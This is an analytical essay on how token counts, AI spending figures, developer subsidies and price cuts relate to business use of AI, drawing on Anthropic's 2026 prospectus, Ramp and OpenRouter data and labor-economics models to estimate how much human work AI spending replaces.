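Uber, which had also ranked its engineers on leaderboards, then spent its whole 2026 AI budget in the first few months of the year. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was very hard to connect the usage figures to more useful features for customers. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* reports a consultant's account of an unnamed client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' Claude licenses. That account is secondhand and extreme, but large swings in spending were common. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) found that AI costs at the biggest spenders jumped by 50% or more in about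 one month out of four.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' use of AI and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports that other large companies turned to smaller models, or to software that sends only the hardest requests to the most expensive models.

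Uber gives a different account. In August its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had lowered its costs without restricting access. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, reports that Naga credited better caching, a different default model, and letting engineers see what they were spending per hour. By then, four times as many employees were using the strongest AI tools. Naga did not say whether Uber's computing use had gone up or down. An outsider who saw only the bill might have concluded that Uber was cutting back on AI, even as AI was spreading through the company.

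The effects of the contests and the caps are hard to see in the totals. OpenRouter's monthly volume grew more than fivefold between April and September 2026, and Google's API traffic kept climbing. The capped companies may buy too little through these channels to matter, or growth elsewhere may have outweighed their cuts. Some of OpenRouter's growth may even come from firms looking for cheaper models, since its marketplace offers hundreds. Models whose weights anyone can download accounted for 69.4% of the sampled tokens there and 24.5% of the spending.

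### Would another count be better?

Output tokens exclude the text an agent rereads, so a longer run inflates them far less than it inflates total tokens. They still include hidden reasoning, and padded answers still raise the count. OpenAI researchers compared output tokens with business results in a study of more than 17 million messages from over 1,500 organizations that use ChatGPT Enterprise. State of AI reports that, after adjustment for company size and industry, revenue per employee was "not meaningfully associated with output tokens per employee". Some association would be expected if output tokens measured the work AI takes over from employees. But the study did not cover those organizations' use of other developers' models.

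Agentic tokens come closer to measuring delegated work, because a model that calls a tool is doing more than producing text. OpenRouter can also record them without judging what a conversation is about, which is partly why Borri and colleagues use them to study hiring. However, they include all the context that an agent rereads, so an agent that takes 20 steps to issue a refund uses far more of them than one that takes five. Counting agentic responses instead would remove the effect of growing context, but the 20-step agent would still score four times as high for the same refund.

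A count of completed tasks would be the most useful measure, but nobody publishes one for the whole market. AI developers see the requests but usually not how the output was used, such as whether a programmer kept the code. Their customers could count completed tasks, but the counts are commercially sensitive and companies define completion differently. Every company that Forbes asked about AI costs, including Zapier, could state its spending, but no two measured the return in the same way. Wong and two colleagues, all affiliated with Yasu, a company with a product for tracking AI costs, wanted to rate firms' token use the way the ENERGY STAR program rates buildings. They found that token records contain no measure of output to compare the tokens with, so their index scores caching and choice of model instead.

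Fin can bill per outcome because it does one kind of job. A market-wide count of tasks would need weights, since translating a sentence and rebuilding a database would each count as one. The natural weight is the time a person would need, which someone would have to estimate for every kind of task.

Developers could publish more useful figures than a total without solving these problems. Their billing already separates new input, cached input and output, so they must have most of the numbers. Google could split its monthly total into these categories, separate consumer products from business customers, and report the number of requests. Readers could then check The Decoder's claim about reasoning models. The likely obstacle is commercial, because a detailed breakdown could show competitors where a developer's customers are and might make the growth look less impressive.

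## How do subsidies, price cuts and accounting distort spending figures?

Spending data avoid some of the problems with token counts because someone in the company eventually has to approve the bill. But the bill depends on what developers charge, and they have often charged less than their models cost them. AI spending can therefore fall because AI got cheaper, even if firms use just as much of it, or rise because a developer stopped selling at a loss, even if firms delegate no more work.

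### What "subsidized" can mean

People use the word "subsidy" for three different situations, one of which is a price below the cost of serving the customer. For example, a retailer might pay $350 a month for a support assistant on the top price tier, while the computers that answer its customers cost the developer $400 a month. The developer then loses more money with every conversation.

If the computing costs only $150, the retailer's payment covers it, but the retailer's share of the developer's research and model training might come to another $300, which would put the price below full cost. A developer in this position wants more customers, since each one helps pay for models the developer has already trained.

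Flat fees and free credits can also give a buyer more tokens than the same money would buy at list price. An employee on a $20 monthly plan who uses tokens with a list price of $60 in a month gets a two-thirds discount. The developer may still make money on that employee if the tokens cost $15 to process.

Each subsidy would end differently. A developer that sells below the cost of serving has to raise its price, cut its costs or drop the customer. One that doesn't cover its training costs can grow until its revenue covers them. One that loses money on heavy subscribers can limit their use without raising the price.

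### Anthropic's costs

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added unaudited third-quarter results. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, restates the accounts in detail. The table uses figures from that profile and from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The figures for compute (the computing capacity that a developer buys or rents) in the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

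| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | About $3.4 billion | About $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Compute expense per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |

The compute expense covers more than answering customers' requests, so Sacra warns that these figures do not establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. But they do show that the computing used to serve customers cost at most 58 cents per dollar of third-quarter revenue, no matter how Anthropic divided its computers between customers and research. That excludes fees to the cloud companies that resell its models, but on average Anthropic was probably charging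 well above what it cost to serve customers.

Until recently, Anthropic's prices were far below full cost. Its 2025 operating loss exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that cites Reuters. That means it spent at least $2.70 for every dollar of revenue. Over the first nine months of 2026 it spent about $1.04 per dollar, so prices 4% higher would have covered the operating loss if customers had bought as much.

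Even that small gap overstates the subsidy in one respect, because the third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, which are unrelated to the cost of running a model. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its "adjusted" operating margin, 15% for the quarter, also excludes share-based pay. That pay is a real cost of employing researchers, so the adjusted figure overstates the company's profitability.

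Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to those charges and to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It did not say how much more. If short-term capacity costs twice as much, the same capacity under long contracts would have cost $2.5 billion, and total compute costs would have equaled 43% of revenue.

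Net loss is a far worse guide to subsidies. Anthropic's was $104 billion for the nine months, about three times its revenue. But $94 billion of that came from changes in the recorded value of convertible notes and similar financing, which investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, when its net loss was about $80 billion.

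### Subscriptions and free use

Anthropic can charge more than its costs on average and still lose money on some customers, most likely heavy users on flat-rate plans. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of revenue, and the rest came from usage-based charges. Individual plans cost $20, $100 or $200 a month.

When a discounted plan ends, the price increase shows how large the discount was. *Causely* noted that Anthropic's move from per-seat to per-token billing could triple the cost for heavy business users, which implies they had been getting about $3 worth of tokens for each dollar. Anthropic would lose money on them if a dollar's worth of tokens at list price cost more than 33 cents to process. The accounts show only that this cost is probably below 58 cents on average, which isn't enough to tell whether heavy subscribers were unprofitable or only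 less profitable.

Anthropic now charges from $20 a month per seat for its self-service enterprise plan and bills all usage at API rates, so a large part of its business revenue is free of this distortion. Credits cause a different one. A startup using free credits generates tokens but no payment, and when the credits run out, its recorded spending jumps even though its use of AI has not changed.

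OpenAI's finances are less well documented. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus, but the public figures don't allow the same calculation. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI has been testing advertisements in its free and cheap versions. Free use is a subsidy that adds to token totals but not to spending. Sacra reports that OpenAI has also cut its API prices aggressively to win developers, but a price cut can come from lower costs as easily as from a willingness to lose money.

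### Run-rate and reported revenue

Figures for Anthropic's annual revenue in the autumn of 2026 range from $35 billion to $80 billion, depending on the period used. Its revenue over the 12 months to September 30 was $35 billion. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion, and Sacra estimated run-rate revenue at $80 billion at the end of October. The figures differ this much because the business was growing so fast.

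Comparing a run-rate with a full year's revenue can exaggerate growth. Sacra's $80 billion run-rate for Anthropic is more than 17 times the $4.6 billion in revenue that the company reported for 2025. But Sacra's run-rate for the end of 2025 was $9 billion, so the run-rate grew about ninefold in ten months.

Run-rates have an advantage for forecasting because they come out sooner. In a funding announcement on May 28, Anthropic (2026) said that its run-rate had passed $47 billion that month. The second-quarter accounts, which became public months later, work out to $46 billion a year, close to the announced figure. But companies publish run-rates when it suits them, usually while raising money, and one month of usage-based sales doesn't guarantee that the next will be as good. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers make no multi-year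 commitment.

### Who counts the cloud dollar?

Many companies buy models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the two main developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, record those sales differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the example of a customer who buys $1 worth of tokens through a cloud partner. Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue and lists the partner's cut as a marketing cost, while OpenAI books only its own share, about 20 cents. These methods are called gross and net reporting, and US rules allow both. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main seller, while Anthropic treats the cloud companies as distributors. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* says this difference makes the two companies hard to compare.

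The effect is large, since nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the three cloud marketplaces. If Anthropic had booked only 20 cents of each of those dollars, its reported revenue would have been about $9.8 billion instead of $16.3 billion. This only illustrates the scale, because Anthropic's actual share of those sales may be quite different from OpenAI's.

The difference can also make AI spending appear to change when it hasn't. When a company moves $1 of monthly spending from Claude on Amazon's cloud to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's, Anthropic's revenue falls by $1 and OpenAI's rises by 20 cents. The two developers' combined revenue falls by 80 cents, although the company spends as much on AI as before.

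Gross reporting is more useful for studying business demand because it records what the buyer paid, but it also makes double counting easier. Suppose a coding tool company charges its users $1 and pays Anthropic 70 cents of that for the model. An analyst who adds the two companies' revenues would count $1.70 of AI spending, although users spent only $1.

Such resellers may be among Anthropic's largest customers. Two unnamed buyers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, and the Chinese article repeats investors' speculation that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10%, but the top five still accounted for about a quarter of revenue. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, together making up 74% of Anthropic's revenue. If one or two resellers switched suppliers, Anthropic's total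 revenue could therefore change even if final users worked as before.

Some of the revenue is unrelated to automating a customer's work. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers breaking its policies or terms. Fried reports that some outside experts suspect much of this is distillation, in which a rival queries a company's model an enormous number of times to train its own model.

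### How far prices have fallen

Developers' list prices for tokens fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, according to calculations in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) based on several price databases. A statistical test suggested a break in the trend in May 2024, which Du interprets as the point when competition replaced technical progress as the main cause of the cuts.

Customers rarely get the full benefit of a fall in prices, because they tend to switch to better, more expensive models. Ramp's effective price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September. Ramp's November report showed a further 21% fall over a month.

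When the price drops by a fraction *c*, keeping spending constant requires tokens to grow by

*c* / (1 − *c*)

After a 41% price cut, token volume must rise 69% to keep spending level, because each token brings in only 59% as much. It must rise 27% after a 21% cut and reach ten times its original level after a 90% cut. If the autumn fall started from the September price, Ramp's customers were paying about $0.54 by October, and their token volume had to be more than twice the March level to keep their bill from shrinking.

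Total spending grew by 1.65% in October while token volume kept rising. If the same buyers paid 21% less per token, they must have bought about 29% more tokens. A forecaster with only the spending figure would have reported that business use of AI had almost stopped growing.

Anthropic's prices fell much less than Ramp's average. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company's estimate that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. At unchanged prices, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, up 52% instead of 47%, so the reductions and discounts cut the average price by only 3% to 4%.

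The two sources cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the fall in Ramp's figure came from changes in what customers bought. Some probably moved to cheaper models, from Anthropic or its rivals. Others probably started using agents, which lower the average price per token without any discount. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a single question with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.8 cents, or $7.20 per million tokens.

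The earlier ten-step agent job reads 65,000 tokens, of which 54,000 are repeats. If it writes 5,000 tokens and the developer charges a tenth of the normal price for the repeats, the job costs about 16.6 cents, or $2.37 per million tokens. The effective price has fallen by two-thirds, but the customer is spending nine times as much. A falling effective price can therefore mean that firms are giving agents longer jobs.

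### Does cheaper AI mean more AI?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of one, a small price cut leaves spending unchanged. Above one, spending rises as prices fall, but by a smaller percentage than use, so spending growth understates the growth in use. Below one, spending falls even though customers are using more.

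*State of AI*, the study of OpenRouter's traffic, gives the lowest estimate. Across models on the marketplace, a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. If price cuts changed usage by the same proportion, Ramp's 41% price fall would have raised token volume by about 3% and reduced spending by almost 40%.

But the study compares different models at different prices, and the expensive ones are usually better. People pay more for that quality, which hides much of the effect of price. The study also describes a segmented market, where customers with demanding work stay with expensive models and high-volume use goes to cheap ones. Its figure therefore probably greatly underestimates how much usage grows when one model gets cheaper.

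Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that classifies the tasks people give Claude, has a similar limitation. In September 2025 it found that the tasks API customers ran most often tended to cost more than rarer ones, which Anthropic took as a sign that customers were not very sensitive to price. The pattern probably arises because companies first automate valuable work that models do well, such as programming, and this work happens to need many tokens, rather than because higher prices increase use.

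A better test would follow one model before and after a price cut. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes suitable data from OpenRouter, which publishes each model's price and daily token use. The test would still have to separate new use from switching. When a developer halves its price, some of the increase in its tokens comes from customers who leave a rival, and their switching does not add to the total work that firms give to AI.

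Ramp's October figures seem to fit a price elasticity slightly above one, since token volume rose by about enough to offset the fall in price. They are weak evidence that the lower price caused the increase, because volume was already climbing before the autumn price fall, and longer agent jobs both raise volume and lower the average price. The true elasticity for business use is probably between the OpenRouter estimate and Ramp's, and that range is too wide to infer with any confidence how much work AI is doing from how much businesses spend on it.

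### Price per finished task

A company that automates a job cares about the cost of getting it done, which depends on how many tokens each attempt takes and how often an attempt succeeds:

Price per finished task = effective price × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

For example, the retailer could run refunds on a cheap model at $0.50 per million tokens. Each attempt takes 200,000 tokens and half the attempts succeed, so a finished refund costs 20 cents. A stronger model costs $2 per million tokens but uses only 60,000 per attempt and succeeds nine times out of ten, so a finished refund costs about 13 cents. The stronger model's token price is four times as high, but each finished refund costs the retailer a third less, even before counting the staff time spent on failed refunds.

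If the retailer switches to the stronger model, its effective price quadruples, its token volume falls by more than 80% and its spending falls by a third, while the number of refunds stays the same. Each of these changes would give a different and wrong picture of automation at the firm.

Developers can also change the price of a task by altering the tokenizer, even if the price per token stays the same. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% more tokens, a document that used to cost $1 to process costs $1.10. Cutting the token price by about 9% would bring the cost back to $1, but the cut would look like real savings for customers in a price index.

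### If the subsidies ended

Current use may be inflated because Anthropic ran at a loss in 2025, with investors paying for well over half of what it spent, and many customers got used to AI at those prices. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already pulled back because of usage charges, and the spending limits at Uber and AT&T are consistent with that. The biggest buyers on Ramp are also mostly venture-backed companies, so a downturn could cut off funding for both sellers and buyers at the same time.

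Developers may instead be able to stop losing money without raising prices, because their costs are falling fast. Anthropic's spending per dollar of revenue fell from at least $2.70 to $1.04 while it was cutting prices. It expects to replace the compute it now rents at short notice with cheaper long-term capacity. Competition also makes a large price rise difficult, since Chinese developers such as Moonshot publish models that American providers can offer at low prices.

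The second case is stronger for developers' prices as a whole. Anthropic would have needed prices about 30% higher to earn a 20% operating margin on its nine-month sales, assuming customers bought the same amount. Higher prices would have reduced usage, by about 2% if elasticity were as low as the OpenRouter estimate and by 23% if it were one. If usage grew as fast as Google's API traffic did over the past year, two months of growth would make up even the larger loss.

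Large companies are especially able to absorb higher prices. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that this spending was less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter. If Anthropic doubled its prices, their expenses would rise by less than another 0.1%. A firm that spends such a small share of its expenses on AI will keep using it for any task where it clearly saves labor.

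The argument that use is inflated is stronger for flat plans. A subscriber whose costs triple will probably drop the least valuable jobs first. Token volume would then fall while spending per remaining token rose. A forecaster relying on tokens would conclude that businesses were pulling back from AI, while one relying on spending might conclude that they were expanding their use, though the number of valuable tasks had hardly changed.

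Prices could also fall because demand weakens. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $214 billion of the total is conditional or carries a right to withdraw before the agreements take effect, but much of the rest is fixed.

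*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) warns that Anthropic's compute commitments would squeeze its margins if customers slowed their spending. A developer that has already paid for idle computers gains from almost any sale, so it has a reason to cut prices further. Spending would then fall faster than use, and the fall in revenue would exaggerate how much work firms had taken back from AI.

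## How much labor does a dollar of AI spending replace?

Even a spending series free of subsidies and price changes would not be enough to forecast jobs. A forecaster would have to convert AI spending into the wages that firms stop paying for the same work, and then account for growth in sales. When AI cuts a firm's costs, the firm can lower its prices and sell more, and the extra sales create work for people.

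### From the AI bill to the wage bill

The conversion needs two numbers besides spending:

Wages displaced = spending × share that replaces people ÷ cost ratio

The share excludes AI that does work no employee would have done. The cost ratio is what AI costs per dollar of human work it replaces. Suppose a support employee costs the online retailer $24 an hour and needs five minutes for a refund, so the labor costs $2. The stronger model in the earlier example finished a refund for about 13 cents, a ratio of about 0.07, so a dollar spent on tokens would replace about $15 of labor. Fin would cost $0.99 for the same refund, a ratio of about 0.5, so a dollar spent on Fin would replace about $2 of labor.

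*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens 2026, Ramp) uses firms' payments to AI developers and freelance marketplaces to estimate cost ratios of 0.03 and 0.30, meaning that 3 or 30 cents of AI spending replaces a dollar of wages. If half of $1 billion in annual AI spending replaces people, that $500 million displaces about $17 billion of wages at the lower ratio and about $1.7 billion at the higher one. At $80,000 a year per job, that is about 208,000 jobs or about 21,000.

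Even these figures may be too low. Stevens compared the fall in freelance spending with the whole increase in AI spending, so his ratios may already account for AI spending that replaced nobody. If so, halving the spending would adjust for it twice.

The lower ratio cannot apply to most business spending, though. Menlo Ventures put that spending at $177 billion, which would displace nearly $3 trillion of wages at a ratio of 0.03 and a share of one half. Payroll statistics would almost certainly show a loss of that size, even if new work offset part of it.

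The share can vary as widely as the ratio. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, who said that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. His team does deep learning research, so much of that computing probably replaces nobody. The same article mentions Amos Bar-Joseph, the chief executive of Swan AI, who boasted about his Anthropic bill and said he was "scaling with intelligence, not headcount". His AI spending may replace people he would otherwise have hired. This displacement produces no layoffs, so a forecaster would have to estimate how many people the company would employ without AI.

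The formula links a level of spending to a level of displaced wages. If firms spend $1 billion every year at a constant cost ratio, they keep the same people out of work each year but displace nobody new. New displacement comes from growth in spending or a fall in the cost ratio. If the ratio drops from 0.30 to 0.15 because AI gets cheaper, the same $1 billion displaces twice as much labor with no change in the spending data.

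The ratio of AI spending to labor replaced could also rise. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that forecasts based on the length of the tasks AI agents can finish leave out the agents' cost. Firms also have reason to automate the work with the biggest savings early, so the next dollar they spend may replace less labor than the average dollar did.

### Cheaper output sells more

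The formula above counts only the labor that AI takes over. The number of jobs also depends on how much more the firms sell. Economists have a standard result for two inputs, usually labor and capital, which Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, counts among the most important in the theory of labor demand. With AI in the place of capital, it reads:

Change in labor demand = AI's cost share × (elasticity of substitution − elasticity of demand for the product) × change in AI's price

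All changes are percentages. AI's cost share is AI spending as a fraction of total costs. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms raise their use of AI relative to labor when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor. The elasticity of demand is defined as it was for tokens, but here it applies to the product the firm sells.

At two hypothetical businesses, AI makes up 5% of costs and labor the rest. One is a payroll bureau, whose clients need their staff paid whatever the service costs. The other is a translation agency, whose clients would have many more documents translated if the price fell. If the price of AI falls by 10%, total costs fall by 0.5% at both businesses, and competition forces them to pass the saving on to customers.

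| After a 10% fall in AI's price | Payroll bureau | Translation agency |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Elasticity of demand | 0.3 | 2 |
| Labor per unit of output | −0.40% | −0.75% |
| Output sold | +0.15% | +1.00% |
| Jobs | −0.25% | +0.25% |
| AI use | +7.75% | +15.25% |
| AI spending | −2.25% | +5.25% |
| AI's cost share | From 5.0% to 4.9% | From 5.0% to 5.2% |

Labor per unit of output falls at both businesses, and faster at the translation agency. But the agency's sales grow by more than its labor per unit shrinks, so it hires. A forecaster who treated AI spending as a sign of displacement would wrongly expect more jobs at the bureau, where AI spending fell, and fewer at the agency, where it rose.

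This happens because AI's cost share and employment depend on different comparisons. When AI gets 10% cheaper, its cost share rises only if firms increase their use of AI relative to labor by more than 10%, which requires an elasticity of substitution above one. Jobs fall if the elasticity of substitution exceeds the elasticity of demand, even if both are below one. If the payroll bureau's elasticity of substitution were 1.5 instead of 0.8, AI's share of the bureau's costs would rise and the bureau's jobs would fall by 0.6%.

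The two comparisons are the same when the elasticity of demand is one, and a rising cost share then does mean fewer jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, uses the rule that cheaper AI reduces demand for labor when the elasticity of substitution is above one. The rule holds there because the model assumes an elasticity of one between ordinary capital and the combination of AI and labor, and this elasticity acts as the elasticity of product demand. Real industries can have a different elasticity of demand, so the rule may not hold for them.

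### What the elasticities might be

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution mostly predate modern AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States but warns that this range describes traditional capital. If the same range applied to AI, price cuts would shrink AI's share of firms' costs, so a falling share would not be evidence that automation had stalled.

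Token markets might offer a more direct estimate, because the price elasticity of AI use is almost the same as the elasticity of substitution as long as AI is a small part of costs. In the table, a 10% price cut raises AI use by 7.75% when the elasticity of substitution is 0.8 and by 15.25% when it is 1.5.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how token use responds to price on OpenRouter, where several companies often host the same freely downloadable model at different prices. They held model quality constant by tracking each host's price and daily tokens. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens.

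That figure includes customers who only moved from one host to another, some of them automatically, because OpenRouter's software can choose the host partly by price. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect a much smaller elasticity for the market as a whole, at least in the short run. Firms may need months or years to reorganize work around cheaper AI, so the long-run elasticity could be higher. Fortune (2026) reports that spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, but better models and new customers contributed to that growth along with lower prices.

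The elasticity of demand differs by industry. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, criticizes the usual models of production for leaving out the demand side. Richer households do not necessarily buy more cars or fridges, but they are likely to buy more health care. The review concludes that AI could affect jobs more strongly if it mainly automates industries with inelastic demand.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) isolates the effect of product demand in a simulated labor market where firms hire both people and AI workers. AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points with a demand elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4, and by 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8, which is too little to distinguish from zero. AI did about a third of the work in all these runs, so a record of AI use would have looked much the same whether unemployment rose sharply or hardly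 at all. In the low-elasticity runs, an average of 21.6 jobs were lost, 13.0 through reduced hiring and 8.6 through dismissals, so layoff counts alone would miss more than half of the losses. These figures depend on the design of the simulation and are not forecasts.

### Where the two-input result breaks down

The result holds only for small price changes, and AI's have been large. If both elasticities stay constant, a 90% fall in AI's price would cut the payroll bureau's jobs by about 4.5% and raise the translation agency's by about 11%. Multiplying the table's figures by nine would give a change of only 2.25% at each firm.

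The result also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that a firm that doubles all its inputs doubles its output. Large firms may find it easier than small ones to run on software. If so, a firm's growth would change its mix of AI and labor even if prices stayed constant.

The result assumes that wages are fixed and that firms can hire as many people as they want at those wages. If payroll clerks have few other jobs to go to, lower demand for their work may reduce their pay more than their employment. Lower pay would also make automation less attractive. A forecaster who watched only employment would miss some of the effect.

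Estimates of product demand need to match the group of firms being studied. *Notes on Labor Demand* (Angrist 2017) treats the production method as a firm's choice and product demand as a feature of the whole market. A translation agency that cuts its prices can take customers from rivals, so its sales may rise far more than the industry's. Jobs can therefore grow at the firms that buy the most AI while the industry as a whole loses jobs.

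For a whole economy, Hamermesh recommends a version that holds output constant at full employment. That removes the sales effect, so every fall in AI's price would reduce the demand for labor. This is probably too pessimistic for AI, because a large fall in its price would increase what the economy can produce.

### Automation as a change in who does which task

The two-input result treats cheaper AI like cheaper machinery, which firms use more of throughout their business. Automation often works differently, by moving a particular task from people to software. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a range of tasks, ordered from those where machines have the greatest advantage to those where people do. Firms give every task below some cutoff to capital, which includes software, and the rest to people. Automation moves the cutoff up. The wage bill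 then follows from an identity:

Wage bill = value added × labor's share of value added

Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays for materials and services from other firms. Suppose a company has value added of $10 million and ten equally valuable tasks, of which people do six. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share is 60% and the wage bill is $6 million. AI then takes over one task, and labor's share falls to 50%. If value added stayed the same, the company would pay $1 million less in wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the fall in labor's share the displacement effect, and they show that automation lowers labor's share in an industry whatever the elasticity of substitution.

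But automation also lowers costs, which raises value added and therefore the demand for labor in the tasks people still do. This productivity effect is proportional to what firms save by replacing people. In the example, value added would have to grow by 20%, to $12 million, to bring the wage bill back to $6 million.

At a cost ratio of 0.03, a firm saves 97 cents for each dollar of wages it displaces, and much of that may lead to lower prices and higher sales. At 0.9, it saves only 10 cents. A call center in a low-wage country that pays $1.10 in labor per conversation would have a ratio of 0.9 if it switched to Fin at $0.99. Its workers would lose their jobs, and its customers would gain almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. They consider them a greater threat to employment than highly productive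 ones.

A forecaster who learns that AI has become much cheaper should raise both the estimate of wages displaced per dollar of AI spending and the estimate of how much work lower prices will bring back.

Work lost to automation in one industry can also return in others. Between 1850 and 1870, as machines spread through American farming, labor's share of value added in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Total demand for labor still grew, partly because activity shifted to industry, which used more labor. An AI spending series for one industry would not show such a shift.

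### New tasks

Technology also creates new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting gain for labor the reinstatement effect. Software replaced some office workers but created jobs in programming, database design and computer security. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks changed.

Acemoglu and Restrepo took the change in each industry's labor share and subtracted the part that changes in wages and the price of capital would explain, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.8. They attributed unexplained falls to automation and unexplained rises to new tasks.

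| Effect on US labor demand, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the postwar decades, new tasks almost exactly offset automation. Later, automation sped up and new tasks slowed down, so labor lost about 0.35% a year. Productivity growth, which had done most to raise wages, also slowed from 2.4% to 1.54% a year. One weakness of the method is that it counts anything else that lowers an industry's labor share as automation. When automation and new tasks occur in the same industry within five years, it also subtracts one from the other, so both effects may be larger than estimated.

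The postwar figures make it hard to forecast labor demand from automation spending alone. Firms automated steadily for 40 years, yet labor demand grew about as fast as productivity. AI invoices record the cost of automating a task but not the new tasks people take up. For example, if the retailer hires someone to review its assistant's refunds, that person's pay appears only on the payroll.

### Shifting time within a job

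Most jobs combine several tasks, so AI can take over part of a job without eliminating it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) models how workers then divide their time. It argues that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much AI improves at the occupation's tasks on average and how unevenly that improvement is spread across them.

Suppose two jobs each consist of four equally important tasks. AI becomes 10% cheaper at every task in the first job, while in the second it becomes 40% cheaper at one task and no cheaper at the rest. The average improvement is 10% in both. Workers in the second job can hand over much of the one task and spend more time on the other three, which may make them more valuable to their employer. Workers in the first job have no unaffected tasks to shift their effort to. Hampole and colleagues contrast software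 that files expense reports, a small part of many jobs, with a customer service chatbot, which can affect nearly everything a support worker does.

Much as in the two-input result, the average improvement reduces an occupation's employment within a firm if AI replaces labor in the occupation's tasks more easily than the firm can expand its use of the occupation's output.

Hampole and colleagues tested the model on about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements for listed US companies. They identified each company's uses of AI from the profiles of employees who built AI systems, then matched those uses to the tasks in each occupation. Some companies had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made adoption easier. Hampole and colleagues used this difference to separate the effect of AI from other causes of growth.

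A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure to its employer's AI, a fairly large difference between jobs, reduced the occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation rise in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks increased the share by about 7.5%. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss in exposed occupations.

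These estimates cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment, since they compare jobs with one another. The data end in 2023, so they mostly describe older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts fraud or sales. Current agents can do a wider range of tasks, which could spread exposure more evenly across the tasks in each job and leave workers with fewer tasks to shift to.

### What a forecaster would still need to know

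To estimate displaced wages from AI spending, a forecaster multiplies the spending by the share that replaces people's work, then divides by the ratio of AI cost to wages for that work. Errors in the share and the ratio therefore compound. If the share could be 20% to 80% and the ratio 0.03 to 0.30, $1 billion of spending could displace between $0.7 billion and $27 billion of wages.

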